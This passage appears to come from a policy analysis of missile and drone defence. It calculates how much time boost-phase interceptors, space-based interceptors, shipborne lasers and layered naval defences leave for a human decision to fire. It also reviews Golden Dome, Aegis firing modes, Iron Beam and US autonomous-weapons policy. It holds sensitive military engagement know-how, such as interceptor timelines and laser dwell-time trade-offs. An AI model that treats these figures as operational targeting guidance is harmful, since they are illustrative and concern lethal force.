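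Writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Williams and Dahlgren (2022) were more hopeful. In *Boost-Phase Missile Defense*, they simulated how much of North America a 4 km/s interceptor could protect from a North Korean ICBM with delays of 30, 50 and 75 seconds before firing. Cutting the delay from 50 to 30 seconds gives such an interceptor 20 more seconds of flight, or 80 km at 4 km/s. They concluded that drones patrolling in international airspace could carry interceptors fast enough to stop North Korea's liquid-fuel missiles.

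Williams and Dahlgren also expect better radars and infrared sensors to shorten the delay. That would give a person more time to decide only if the designers reserved the saved seconds for that decision. They could instead use the 80 km to keep the drones farther from North Korea or to cover more of the United States.

### The price of 30 seconds in orbit

Interceptors on satellites don't need foreign bases, and they are the only ones that could get close enough to missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China. But a satellite in low orbit quickly passes out of range of any one place, so the defence needs a great many satellites. Each satellite's weight matters because a rocket has to lift it into space.

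Wright calculates how much the time taken to decide adds to that weight. The target is a solid-fuel missile that burns for three minutes. A constellation of 2,000 satellites, spread evenly over 20 orbits at an altitude of 300 km, puts every part of the sky above 25 degrees latitude within about 500 km of a satellite. The interceptor meets the missile at an altitude of 200 km, just before burnout, so it must travel 500 km sideways and 100 km down, or about 510 km in a straight line.

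The satellites detect the missile 30 seconds after launch and need another 15 seconds to work out where to aim. An interceptor launched immediately after that, at 45 seconds, has 130 seconds to fly. If the defence reserves 30 seconds for a decision, the interceptor leaves at 75 seconds and has 100 seconds to fly. The average speeds below are distance divided by flight time, and the other figures are Wright's.

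| | No decision time | 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fly 510 km | 130 s | 100 s |
| Average speed | 3.9 km/s | 5.1 km/s |
| Speed the booster must add | 4.4 km/s | 6.6 km/s |
| Mass of the interceptor | 610 kg | 1,775 kg |
| Mass of the whole satellite | 855 kg | 2,490 kg |

The interceptor accelerates at 15 g and takes time to reach full speed, so the booster must add more than the average speed. The earlier flyout formula gives nearly identical times.

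Allowing 30 seconds for a decision nearly triples the mass of every satellite, because the interceptor must then fly faster to reach the missile in time. Under the rocket equation, a rocket's mass grows exponentially with the speed it has to add, since extra fuel has to push the rest of the fuel as well as the kill vehicle. In Wright's figures, each additional kilometre per second multiplies the interceptor's mass by about 1.6.

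For all 2,000 satellites, the difference is about 3,270 tonnes. At the roughly $4,200 per kilogram that SpaceX charges for a dedicated Falcon 9 launch, lifting it would cost about $14 billion. Satellites this low last about five years, so replacing them would bring the total to about $55 billion over 20 years. These figures are illustrative and cover only the launches, not the larger satellites.

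The effect of a delay also depends on how tight the schedule already is. Wright's other cases include a constellation with the same number of satellites in groups of five, which lets several interceptors attack missiles launched together but leaves wider gaps between the groups. An interceptor may then have to cover 955 km, and each satellite would weigh almost 20 tonnes even with no decision time. If the decision took 30 seconds, the interceptor couldn't cover that distance, because even accelerating for the whole 100 seconds would take it only about 735 km.

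Against an old liquid-fuel missile that burns for five minutes, the same arrangement needs satellites of 780 kg with no decision time and 1,030 kg with 30 seconds, an increase of only about a third. Allowing time for human judgement therefore adds the least mass against slow missiles and may be impractical against fast ones. Attackers can exploit this by building missiles that burn out sooner. Wright cites US Defense Department studies which found that designers could build ICBMs that burn out in less than a minute, only about 15 seconds after the earliest firing solution.

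A designer can also gain decision time by adding satellites instead of making them heavier. The Arms Control Association, a US group critical of space-based interceptors, compares two versions of a constellation that the CBO costed in 2025. Without decision time, it needs 1,000 interceptors and costs $278.4 billion over 20 years, while 30 seconds of decision time raises this to 2,000 interceptors and $542.4 billion. That is almost $9 billion for each second, far more than the launch costs calculated above. However, these satellites are heavier than the ones in that calculation, at 3,000 kg each, and the total includes building them.

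### What the extra seconds reveal

Waiting gives the defence better information as well as time to think. At 45 seconds, Wright explains, the missile has travelled less than 10 km since the satellites first saw it, so its type and destination are still very uncertain. By 75 seconds it has travelled about 70 km and, if it uses solid fuel, has dropped its first stage, which confirms its fuel type. An interceptor launched too early may chase a rocket that poses no threat, and few others will be close enough to replace it.

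An early shot also needs more steering fuel, because the interceptor has to correct a less accurate first estimate of the missile's path. Wright's table uses the same kill vehicle in both columns, so the 855 kg satellite for the early shot is probably too light. Allowing thirty seconds of decision time may therefore increase the satellite's mass by somewhat less than a factor of three.

The most important disputed number is how long tracking takes. The CBO took its sensor estimate from the physicists' 2003 study, and Wright relies mainly on that study and its successor, both of which Frederick Lamb helped lead. These reports are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

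Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, tested cases in which everything before the interceptor fires, including the decision, takes 15, 30 or 45 seconds. They treat 45 seconds as generous to the defence. They took the 30-second figure from the physicist Gregory Canavan, who argued in 2003 that better satellites would make it possible. The 15-second case would need a highly automated command system and a breakthrough in sensors.

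If Canavan is right, a defence that could wait until 45 seconds to fire would have 15 seconds for a decision without heavier interceptors. Earlier detection would again be a cheap way to gain decision time, as it was for a ship facing a sea-skimming missile. But clouds limit how early a satellite can detect a launch, because it can't see the missile's bright exhaust through thick cloud.

### The Airborne Laser

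A laser has almost no flyout time, even over hundreds of kilometres, so it would seem to remove the problem. The United States spent years developing the Airborne Laser to shoot down missiles during launch. A large aircraft would carry the megawatt-class weapon and circle outside enemy territory. The laser would heat a missile's skin until the missile broke up under the strain of its own acceleration. Its designers intended it for use against shorter-range missiles, but the 2003 study group also examined its use against ICBMs.

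The public design goals were 3 megawatts of power, a beam 1.2 m wide as it left the aircraft, and up to 20 seconds on the target. Put into the same timeline as the interceptors, those figures give a striking result:

> Solid fuel: 170 − 5 − 45 − 20 = 100 seconds to decide
>
> Liquid fuel: 240 − 5 − 65 − 20 = 150 seconds to decide

These are illustrative upper limits, but they are several times the 10 to 40 seconds that even the huge interceptors would leave for a decision. A person could watch the missile for well over a minute, see which way it was heading and perhaps consult someone.

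The airborne laser's limited range prevented this. Kleppner and colleagues found that it could reach about 600 km against liquid-fuel missiles, which would be useful against North Korea but not against Iran unless the aircraft could fly over somewhere like the Caspian Sea. A solid-fuel missile's shell takes about eight times as much energy per square centimetre to break, because it is also the combustion chamber and is built to withstand great heat and pressure. The laser's range against these missiles was about 300 km, too short for any case the group examined.

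If needing eight times the energy only halves the laser's range, then doubling its power would probably have extended the range by only about a quarter. The missile also keeps moving while the operator decides. It is typically 400 to 500 km from its launch site by the end of its burn, so an operator who used all 100 seconds might find it out of range.

The dwell time would also have used up the laser's advantage in a larger attack. Against a solid-fuel missile, the laser has 120 seconds between the firing solution and the last safe moment. At 20 seconds each, six missiles rising together would take all of that time, even if the beam could switch between them instantly. The laser aircraft also needed fighters to protect it, and several laser aircraft had to be available to keep one in position.

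The United States cancelled the Airborne Laser, and Williams and Dahlgren note that none of its boost-phase weapons has got past development. They think more powerful lasers might revive the idea in the longer term.

### Golden Dome and the missing seconds

Boost-phase defence is again official policy. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the missile shield now called Golden Dome, including interceptors in space that can hit missiles as they climb. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) reports that twelve companies have agreements worth up to $3.2 billion to build prototypes by 2028.

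The CBO estimated in May 2026 that stopping ten ICBMs launched almost together would take 7,800 satellites. It acknowledges that this number depends partly on "how quickly they can be launched", in a passage quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* puts the cost at about $720 billion over 20 years.

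Stein and colleagues tried to reproduce the CBO's figure and inferred that it assumes interceptors launch about 15 seconds after the enemy missile does. The CBO doesn't state this delay. If their inference is right, the estimate leaves "functionally no decision time", and they warn that such a system might attack peaceful space launches or small research rockets.

A slower decision could require more satellites. In a rough calculation for a missile that burns for 180 seconds, an interceptor fired at 15 seconds has 165 seconds to fly, while one fired at 75 seconds has 105. At the same speed, the later one would cover about 40% of the area, so the defence would need roughly 19,000 satellites instead of 7,800. Half of that 60-second delay is for the decision, and the other half comes from the more cautious estimate of how long detection and tracking take.

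Gopalaswamy and Dant quote General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, as saying in September 2026 that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more automation as the threat accelerates. They support the programme but complain that the government has bought sensors and interceptors without the rules and software that connect them. They also think a large attack would leave no time for a person to approve each shot. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior US commanders want artificial intelligence to help.

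It isn't publicly known whether Golden Dome's actual design includes time for a person to decide. Lamb and Grego (2026) note in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that the details are still largely secret. The program's leaders have said it will focus first on defending against a missile strike on American leaders or an attack by a country with a small, new missile force. The interceptors may never fly, since Guetlein told Congress in April that the United States won't produce them unless they are affordable and can be built in large numbers (DefenseScoop, 2026).

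That condition encourages designers to leave out decision time, because it adds mass or satellites without increasing the calculated protection. Yet the peacetime approval Guetlein describes would need that time. A person's judgement would be most useful in peacetime, because most of the rockets that satellites detect then are harmless.

If Wright's lighter satellites had to wait 30 seconds for approval, their interceptors would reach about 370 km instead of 510 km, and each would cover only about half of its assigned area. Wright points out that an attacker could track the satellites and launch through the gaps. The United States would have to budget for the 30-second wait before launching the first satellite, because commanders couldn't add the time later by telling operators to be careful.

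## What else saved seconds can buy: held fire, second shots and more targets

Designers of boost-phase defences have to set aside decision time years in advance, because the interceptor could otherwise use those seconds to fly farther. Seconds saved on a ship also have competing uses. The crew can take longer to decide whether to fire, wait for a cheaper weapon, leave time for a second shot or engage more targets.

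### Holding fire for the laser

In a layered defence, the weapon with the longest range determines when the crew must first decide whether to fire. The ship in the earlier examples detects a 300 m/s missile at 28 km and has a usable track 10 seconds later. To destroy the missile as far away as possible, the crew must launch an interceptor as soon as they have that track, which leaves no time to decide. At 600 m/s, the interceptor would meet the missile about 17 km from the ship. Adding a short-range laser wouldn't give the crew more time, because they would already have launched the interceptor. They gain time only if they give up the early shot and let the missile come closer.

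Frank Peterkin, the Pentagon's principal director for directed energy, described this problem in January 2024. He said a commander who would normally fire a missile at a distant threat might have to trust a laser to defeat it later (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon’s directed energy guru sees ‘uncomfortable choices’ ahead for military commanders*). The commander could then keep the more expensive and capable missile for another threat.

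To make that choice, the commander needs to know what the target is, where it is going, when it will arrive and whether the laser can defeat it. If nobody has tested the laser against that type of target, the commander has to rely on how it affects similar targets. Peterkin called this early part of the decision one of the biggest challenges. Working out whether it is safe to wait would therefore take up some of the time the crew gained by waiting.

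The choice is more uncomfortable when the target is faster. Suppose a laser reaches 5 km and must stay on a target for 5 seconds to destroy it, and the crew must destroy the target at least 2 km away. A drone at 50 m/s takes 60 seconds to fly from 5 km to 2 km. If the first burn fails, the crew still has about 52 seconds to launch a 600 m/s interceptor in time.

The 300 m/s missile covers the same 3 km in 10 seconds. If the laser burn fails, the crew has 1.7 seconds to notice and launch the slower interceptor, or 3.3 seconds with one that averages 1,200 m/s. They could launch an interceptor while the laser was still firing, but that would use up the interceptor they were trying to save.

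Waiting for the laser is riskier when the interceptor has a long minimum range. If the ship's only interceptor is a Standard Missile-2 that can't hit a sea-skimmer closer than 9 km, the crew must launch it within 55.8 seconds of detection, even if the missile averages 1,200 m/s. The laser can't start firing until 76.7 seconds after detection, so a crew that waited for it would have only guns and jammers for the 21 seconds in between. These figures are all illustrative.

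Peterkin expected the next generation of lasers to work against cruise missiles mainly in area defence, where the beam can hit a missile from the side. A ship using its laser to protect a nearby ship may get such a shot, but a ship protecting itself usually faces the missile head-on, so its commander has less reason to trust the laser.

The time gained in these examples comes mostly from waiting, and a crew with an interceptor could wait at least as long. But a commander with a laser has a reason to wait, because a successful laser shot saves a missile.

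### Why cost and scarce missiles favour waiting

An American destroyer has 90 or 96 launch cells, and the crew can't refill them while under way. Some hold weapons for attacking land targets or submarines. The Congressional Research Service reports that by mid-February 2024, five destroyers in and around the Red Sea had shot down more than 91 targets, over 70 of them drones. According to a television report that month, the Navy had fired more than 100 Standard Missiles, which cost up to $4 million each, compared with a few dollars for a laser shot.

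*Trump Class Battleships Could Get Megawatt Lasers* (Trevithick and Seck, 2026) reports that the Navy's Admiral Caudle wants directed energy to be "the first solution" against anything in a ship's line of sight. A ship with a suitable laser would then normally hold its interceptor fire. Caudle wants this because the ship could carry more offensive weapons.

Laser Wars' *The Navy's Long Cruise to a Laser Fleet* quotes Caudle telling Congress in May 2026 that each cell used for a defensive missile is "a lost opportunity" for a long-range strike. It notes that nine warships in one carrier group fired 207 Tomahawk cruise missiles during the war with Iran. If all nine were destroyers with 96 cells each, those Tomahawks filled about a quarter of their 864 cells, and defensive missiles may have filled the rest. The defensive share was probably smaller, since some cells could have held anti-submarine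 rockets or unfired Tomahawks.

In *On the Posture of the United States Navy*, a written statement to the Senate, Caudle (2026) says that victory at sea will depend on the ability to "accelerate decisions", which makes it less likely that the Navy would use any spare time for deliberation. Caudle also expects lasers and railguns on the proposed battleship to "dramatically reduce the need" for defensive missiles. Most current ships couldn't follow a laser-first policy anyway. According to Laser Wars, even the newest destroyers have too little spare electricity for powerful lasers.

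The argument for letting missiles come closer is older than these plans. Bryan Clark made it in *Peeling Back the Layers* in the mid-2010s, as an analyst at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a US think tank. Ships were planning to fire two interceptors at each missile, check the result and fire again if necessary. Clark calculated that at that rate, fewer than fifty anti-ship missiles would empty all 96 of a destroyer's launch cells. Clark proposed engaging missiles at 10 to 30 miles with smaller interceptors that fit four to a cell, along with jammers and eventually lasers. CSBA notes that ships otherwise use jammers and directed energy only after their interceptors have failed.

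CSBA's *47 Seconds From Hell* calculates that a missile flying at 3.5 times the speed of sound covers the last 30 nautical miles (56 km) in about 47 seconds. From 200 miles away, it would take about 270 seconds to arrive. A crew that held fire until the missile was 30 nautical miles away could therefore study it for nearly four minutes longer than a crew that fired at 200 miles, provided an aircraft or another ship was tracking it beyond the horizon. They would then have 47 seconds for all their shooting, which Clark admitted would be more stressful.

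Holding fire gives the crew more time to judge whether a contact is hostile, but less time to correct a failed defence. It also brings several weapons into use at once. Clark considered automated aids essential for matching weapons to missiles, because no person could assign the targets fast enough. A person might still use the minutes before firing to decide whether to shoot.

Another CSBA study, described in Seapower magazine, suggested putting short-range lasers on aircraft in the outer ring of the defence. These lasers could shoot early without using the ship's missiles, so the commander wouldn't have to choose between saving missiles and stopping a threat far away. But the decision to fire would again come early, so the crew would lose the time they had gained by waiting.

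### Leaving room for a second shot

A crew can also use spare seconds to try again if a shot misses. In a tactic called "shoot-look-shoot", defenders fire, check whether the shot worked and fire again only if it didn't. *Game Theory in defence applications* (2021), a review of the field, describes a version in which several countries take turns firing at a ballistic missile in flight.

The first shot has to leave early enough for its flight and the check afterwards:

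> Latest moment for the first shot = latest moment for the second shot − time to assess the first − first interceptor's flyout time

Suppose the ship facing the 300 m/s missile has the interceptor that averages 1,200 m/s, and its crew needs 5 seconds to assess the first shot. To destroy the missile by the time it is 2 km away, the crew must launch the second interceptor by 85.0 seconds. The first interceptor must therefore reach the missile by 80.0 seconds, when the missile is 4 km away. The interceptor takes 3.3 seconds to fly that far, so the crew must launch it by 76.7 seconds. Since the track took 10 seconds to form, they have 66.7 seconds to decide.

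With the slower interceptor and one shot, the crew had 73.3 seconds to decide. Doubling the interceptor's speed and adding a second shot leaves them with 6.7 seconds less. The next table gives the decision time in seconds for one, two and three shots, assuming a 5-second check after each miss. All figures are illustrative.

| Shots the crew leaves time for | 300 m/s missile, 600 m/s interceptor | 300 m/s missile, 1,200 m/s interceptor | 1,000 m/s missile, 600 m/s interceptor | 1,000 m/s missile, 1,200 m/s interceptor |
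|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 73.3 | 75.0 | 12.7 | 14.3 |
| Two | 60.8 | 66.7 | none | 2.1 |
| Three | 42.1 | 56.3 | none | none |

Interceptor speed matters more when a crew plans several shots, because a faster interceptor shortens each flight. Against the 300 m/s missile, the faster interceptor gives the crew 1.7 more seconds to decide when planning one shot, 5.8 more for two and 14.2 more for three. Against the 1,000 m/s missile, it makes a second shot possible, but only if the crew decides within 2.1 seconds. A crew that accepts a single shot has 14.3 seconds to decide.

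A second shot is often worth more than the extra time. If each shot has a 70% chance of success and one miss doesn't make another more likely, a second shot cuts the missile's chance of getting through from 30% to 9%. A crew that already knows the missile is hostile would gain little from another 8 seconds of thought. If the crew suspects the contact is an airliner, though, a second shot only makes a mistake more likely to kill people.

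The crew can avoid the trade by firing two interceptors together. They don't need to check the first result, so they regain 8.3 seconds of decision time and have the full 75.0 seconds again. The missile's chance of getting through is still 9%. But they always use two interceptors, while shoot-look-shoot uses 1.3 on average. At $1.3 million each, CSBA's figure for the Evolved Sea Sparrow Missile, firing two together costs an average of about $0.9 million more per target.

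Navies that are short of missiles have a reason to fire earlier instead of holding fire. Clark estimated that firing one interceptor, instead of two, before checking for a hit would at best double the number of incoming missiles a destroyer could stop. The ship would have to start shooting while the target was farther away, to leave time for a second attempt. Against sea-skimming missiles, it would also need an aircraft or another ship to find the target beyond the horizon.

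Checking between shots matters even more when several missiles arrive together, because the crew can concentrate the second round on those that survived the first. In *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, Hong (2026) studies the case where defenders fire all their interceptors at once and can't check results between shots. Hong proves that they should spread identical interceptors as evenly as possible over identical threats, and that this works better than random assignment.

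Suppose a ship has ten interceptors, each with a 70% chance of success, and five missiles are coming. If the crew fires all ten at once, an average of 1.1 missiles get through when targets are assigned at random, and 0.45 when two interceptors go to each missile. If the crew instead fires one at each missile, checks which missiles survived, and divides the other five interceptors among them, an average of 0.13 get through. That is less than a third as many as with two at each missile at once, so a commander facing a salvo has a strong reason to use spare seconds for a second round.

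A laser operator can check for damage while the beam is on and keep firing if the target survives. Against the 300 m/s missile, the laser with a 5 km reach has 5 seconds to spare. The crew can use that time to decide before firing, but each second they use leaves one less in reserve if the burn takes longer than expected.

### One laser, several drones

With several targets, seconds saved on one can go to the next. Suppose a group of drones approaches together at 50 m/s. The laser reaches 5 km, has a dwell time of 5 seconds and needs 3 seconds to move to each new drone. It has 60 seconds before the drones reach 2 km. The time it needs for a group is:

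> Time needed = number of drones × dwell time + (number of drones − 1) × retargeting time

Seven drones take 53 seconds. An eighth would take the total to 61, so the laser stops seven.

If the operator spends 3 seconds approving each drone while the beam is idle, the laser can stop only five. Approving the first drone before it comes within reach raises the number to six, with no time to spare. If the operator approves each following drone while the laser is burning the one before, the laser stops seven again. The operator would then have up to 8 seconds to consider each new drone without delaying the beam, because the laser spends 5 seconds burning the previous drone and 3 seconds turning to the new one.

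The operator may not be able to use all of those 8 seconds. The laser's telescope has to stay on the drone it is burning, so the operator may have to judge the next one from radar or the wide-view camera while also watching for the current drone to fail. A second operator or software could share the work, though the first operator would have to coordinate with either one on which drone comes next.

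The next table shows how many targets the laser stops in several versions of the example. In the third row, the dwell time is proportional to the square of the distance, so it shrinks as the drones get closer. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Targets and laser | Approval never delays the beam | Beam idle for 3 s during each approval |
|---|---|---|
| Drones at 50 m/s, 5 s dwell | 7 | 5 |
| Drones at 50 m/s, 4 s dwell | 9 | 6 |
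| Drones at 50 m/s, dwell falling from 5 s as they approach | 11 | 7 |
| Drones at 100 m/s, 5 s dwell | 4 | 3 |
| Missiles at 300 m/s, 5 s dwell | 1 | 1 |

Cutting the dwell time by a second lets the laser stop nine drones instead of seven. If only seven are coming, the crew could instead start firing 7 seconds later and use that time to decide. If nine are coming, the crew needs every second for shooting. With shorter dwells, pausing for approval also lets more drones through. The pauses reduce the number of drones stopped from seven to five with a steady 5-second dwell, and from eleven to seven when the dwell shrinks as the drones approach.

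The laser has only 10 seconds against missiles flying at 300 m/s, enough for one but not two. A ship could carry two lasers, as the Congressional Research Service suggests, but each would still have time for only one missile.

Weinberg and Kracman (2021) treat two missiles in a similar way in *Armoured Fighting Vehicle Team Performance Prediction against Missile Attacks*, which describes the vehicle-defence model that supplied the earlier dwell times. They add together the times the team takes to defeat the first and second missiles. The team is safe if the total is shorter than the faster missile's flight time.

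That condition is stricter than necessary, because choosing the right firing order can help as much as a faster weapon. Suppose one missile would arrive after 10 seconds and the other after 15. The laser in the example needs 13 seconds to destroy both, so Weinberg and Kracman would count this as a failure. But if it burns the earlier missile first, it finishes after 5 seconds, then turns and destroys the second at 13 seconds, 2 seconds before that missile would have arrived.

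*Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Pandey and Muniraj, 2026) simulates drones defending a site against a swarm of attacking drones. Software chooses the order of targets, ranking the attackers partly by how soon each could reach the site, and assigns defenders to them. It also limits how often a defender changes target, because each change wastes flying time. The defenders stopped 99.9% of the attackers when their sensors were perfect, but only 85.6% when the sensors sometimes missed attackers or gave wrong positions for them. In this case, better information would help more than a shorter pause between targets.

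Neither model includes a person who approves each shot. In Weinberg and Kracman's model, a vehicle that detects a missile passes the target directly to the nearest vehicle that can fire. In Pandey and Muniraj's, software reassigns the drones as new detections arrive. A faster weapon in these models can stop more targets or stop them sooner, but no operator gains time to think.

A high-power microwave weapon has a wide beam, so it can hit many drones at once instead of one after another. Jafari and Anbarjafari report that one such weapon, Epirus's Leonidas, was completely successful in demonstrations against swarms of up to 49 drones. The laser in the example would need about six and a half minutes for 49. The microwave operator would approve a single shot at the whole group, which saves a lot of time but makes it harder to spare a harmless drone in the group.

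### How attackers can take the time back

Attackers can cancel these gains by sending more weapons or faster ones. The laser that can stop seven drones would let an eighth through. If the drones fly at 100 m/s instead of 50, the laser has 30 seconds and stops only four. To stop seven again, it would have to cut its dwell time from 5 seconds to 1.7, which takes about three times the power. Faster drones cost the attacker more, but the defender would also have to pay for a more powerful laser.

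A short reach makes the defender especially vulnerable to large attacks. With a reach of 3 km instead of 5, the laser would have 20 seconds against the 50 m/s drones and would stop two. With a reach below 2.25 km, it would stop none, because the first drone would reach the keep-out distance before the laser completed its burn.

*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a similar threshold in simulated battles between two drone swarms. When the defenders' weapons had too short a range, the attacking swarm became as dangerous as one 10 to 100 times larger. The exact threshold applies only to that simulation, but the result suggests that holding fire is risky when a weapon barely reaches past the keep-out distance.

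An interceptor crew can engage several missiles at once but may run out of ammunition. CSBA says a destroyer could carry at most about 100 long-range interceptors, so even if every one hit, the 101st missile would get through. CSBA also estimated that 100 modern cruise missiles would cost at most $300 million, compared with more than $1.5 billion for the destroyer.

An attacker can also send older missiles first to use up the defender's interceptors before the better missiles arrive. *Changing the Game* (Gunzinger and Dougherty, 2012) includes this tactic in an imagined war in the Persian Gulf and calls lasers "magazine multipliers" because they would save interceptors for the later missiles. But the commander would have to hold back the interceptors and rely on the laser against the first missiles, before knowing how many more were coming.

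## Who or what gives the order to fire

Only automatic equipment works fast enough to hold a laser on a moving drone. A person can still decide whether to shoot, because that decision comes before the beam is on and can take much longer. Whether a person or software decides depends on how an armed force sets up its battle management system and on what its rules allow.

### What a laser has to do by itself

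A person typically needs a quarter of a second to react to something they see. In that time, a drone crossing in front of a laser at 38.5 m/s moves almost 10 m. The beam has to stay on a spot a few centimetres wide, so cameras, software and fast-steering mirrors have to make the fine corrections, and adaptive optics has to work even faster.

Choosing where to aim is less demanding, because the laser needs only one aim point per target. Operators have done this by eye, and the Naval Postgraduate School's software can now do it for one type of drone. A person can do it against a single slow drone, but probably not against a swarm when each burn lasts only a second or two.

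| Task | When it happens | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting for the air | Thousands of times a second | Automatic equipment only |
| Holding the beam on one spot | Many times a second | Automatic equipment only |
| Choosing the aim point | Once per target | A person or software |
| Judging whether the target has failed | During the burn | A person or software |
| Identifying the target | Before firing, over seconds or minutes | A person, often with help from software |
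| Consenting to fire | Once per target or group | A person, or software that people have authorised |
| Stopping the beam | During the burn | A person, if the burn lasts long enough |

Some supporters of lasers argue that these weapons inherently need artificial intelligence (AI). Shepherd, in *AI, Directed Energy*, calls directed energy a "natural companion for AI" because it works at the speed of light and many variables affect each shot. But Shepherd would have AI support a human operator in finding targets, limiting damage to bystanders, maintenance and battle planning, and does not list consent to fire among its tasks. The fastest tasks don't need AI in the modern sense, since engineers were building adaptive optics decades before today's machine learning.

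The division is less clear in practice. Software that recognises a Reaper drone in order to find its weak spot has also identified it, and a busy operator may accept that identification without checking it. Once software finds, tracks and aims, waiting for the operator's consent may be the only remaining delay before the laser fires. In the earlier example, pausing for approval cut the number of drones stopped from seven to five. Commanders don't have to automate consent just because a laser beam travels at the speed of light, but a large attack gives them a strong reason to do it.

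### How Aegis authorises a shot

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, connects each ship's radar, computers and weapons, including the HELIOS laser on USS Preble. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes its four modes in the book *Army of None* (2018). In manual mode, people carry out most of the engagement. The semi-automatic and Auto SM modes automate more of the steps, but a person still has to act before a missile leaves the ship. Only the fourth mode, Auto-Special, lets Aegis fire by itself at whatever fits the crew's criteria, unless someone stops it.

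The first three modes therefore use human approval, and Auto-Special uses human supervision. The crew write the criteria in advance, using features such as a contact's speed, height and direction. In Auto-Special, much of the human judgement happens then, perhaps days before an attack. The crew can also cut the firing circuit with a physical switch.

A laser would rarely change which mode a crew needs. Suppose the crew needs 20 seconds to identify a contact, check the rules and approve a shot. Against the 300 m/s missile in the earlier examples, they would have 71.7 to 75.0 seconds to decide, depending on which of the three weapons they used, so they could approve each shot. Against the 1,000 m/s missile, they would have only 11.0 to 14.3 seconds, which is too little with any of the weapons. The choice of weapon would matter more if the crew had to destroy the missile far from the ship. These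 figures are illustrative.

Neither the Navy nor Lockheed Martin appears to have published which modes apply to HELIOS. The crew would probably need different criteria for this laser, because a rule that works for an interceptor in any weather could lead them to waste time firing the laser in fog.

### Iron Dome and Iron Beam under one control centre

Iron Dome's software predicts where each rocket will land, and the system ignores those heading for open ground. By most public accounts, an operator in the control centre then approves the interception. Israel hasn't made clear how much of this a crew can hand over to software during a heavy attack.

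Israel ran Iron Beam from this control centre in its June 2026 tests, which simulated attacks by rockets, cruise missiles and drones, Binnie reports in *Israeli MoD announces Iron Dome upgrade*. The defence ministry presented the upgrades as an answer to saturation attacks, saying they helped the system deal with "high rates and volumes of fire".

Two accounts differ on who chooses the weapon. Greenberg writes that joint control would let commanders switch between missiles and the laser based on the type of threat, which weapons are available, and cost (a Tamir interceptor costs about $50,000, far more than a laser shot). Egozi, in *AI-Driven Iron Beam Laser Air Defense Delivered to IDF*, writes that algorithms select the weapon and that software enables "split-second engagement decisions". Egozi's article is the weaker source because it describes Iron Beam as operational in December 2025,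 a claim the IDF later contradicted.

Both accounts could be partly right, since software may recommend a weapon that a commander then accepts. Neither explains who consents to the shot, which is a separate decision from choosing the weapon. A person could approve destroying a target and let software pick the cheapest way to do it. The operator would still need to know which weapon the software had picked, because the weapon determines the latest moment to fire.

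### Stopping a shot after firing

A person who notices a mistake after firing may still have time to correct it. A laser operator can switch off the beam. Whether a crew can stop an interceptor depends on its type. Most versions of the Standard Missile-2 home on radar energy that the ship bounces off the target, so the crew can make the missile miss by turning off that radar beam. Crews can also order some interceptors to self-destruct. Others carry their own radar and can finish the flight without help from the ship, so the crew can't stop them unless it can send a self-destruct order.

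The value of a faster interceptor depends on whether the crew can abort it after launch. If the crew waits until the latest moment to fire at the 300 m/s missile, the slower interceptor leaves 73.3 seconds before launch and 3.3 seconds of flight. The faster one leaves 75.0 seconds before launch and 1.7 seconds of flight. If the crew can abort either one until it hits, they have 76.7 seconds to prevent a mistake in both cases, because the extra speed only moves 1.7 seconds from after launch to before it.

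The laser also gives 76.7 seconds, 71.7 before firing and 5 during the burn. Time before firing is usually more useful, because the crew can use it without wasting an interceptor or depending on a radio link. But if the interceptor can't be aborted, only the time before launch counts, and the faster interceptor gives the crew 1.7 more seconds.

Under human supervision, faster interception can leave less time to correct a mistake. Suppose software launches an interceptor as soon as it has a usable track, when the missile is 25 km away. The next table shows how many seconds a supervisor would have in which to stop the engagement. All the figures are illustrative and assume that a supervisor can abort the interceptors until they hit.

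| Weapon firing by itself at the first opportunity | Before firing | After firing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor at 600 m/s | 0 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Interceptor at 1,200 m/s | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Laser with 5 km reach and 5 s dwell | 66.7 | 5.0 | 71.7 |

Doubling the interceptor's speed gives the supervisor 11 fewer seconds. The laser gives the supervisor much more time, but only because it cannot fire until the missile comes within reach. A laser that could reach 25 km and needed 5 seconds to destroy a missile at that range would leave the supervisor only those 5 seconds, unless the designers made the software delay firing.

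A supervisor also can't use every second of a burn, because seeing the problem, recognising it and acting could easily take 2 or 3 seconds. At 2 km the burn might last only 0.8 seconds, too short for most people to change their minds. More powerful lasers shorten the burn further, and a high-power microwave weapon needs only microseconds, which leaves no time to intervene.

Switching off a laser doesn't undo the harm already done. After 3 of the 5 seconds, the target has absorbed about three-fifths of the heat and may keep flying, though damaged. If the target is a crewed aircraft, the beam may have injured the pilot's eyes almost at once.

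The chance to abort could matter much more on longer flights. Wright's space-based interceptor would fly for 130 seconds if it launched as soon as satellite data showed where to aim. Commanders could in principle launch it immediately and decide during the flight, instead of reserving 30 seconds beforehand. They would need a reliable way to cancel the interceptor, and every false alarm would use up an interceptor and leave a gap in orbit.

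### What US policy requires

The main American policy on who may fire is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the 2012 version, noting that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in it, although a US general had assumed otherwise.

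The directive does require a special review for many autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. According to a Congressional Research Service (2026) briefing, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in case of "urgent military need". Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, including the reason and how long it will last.

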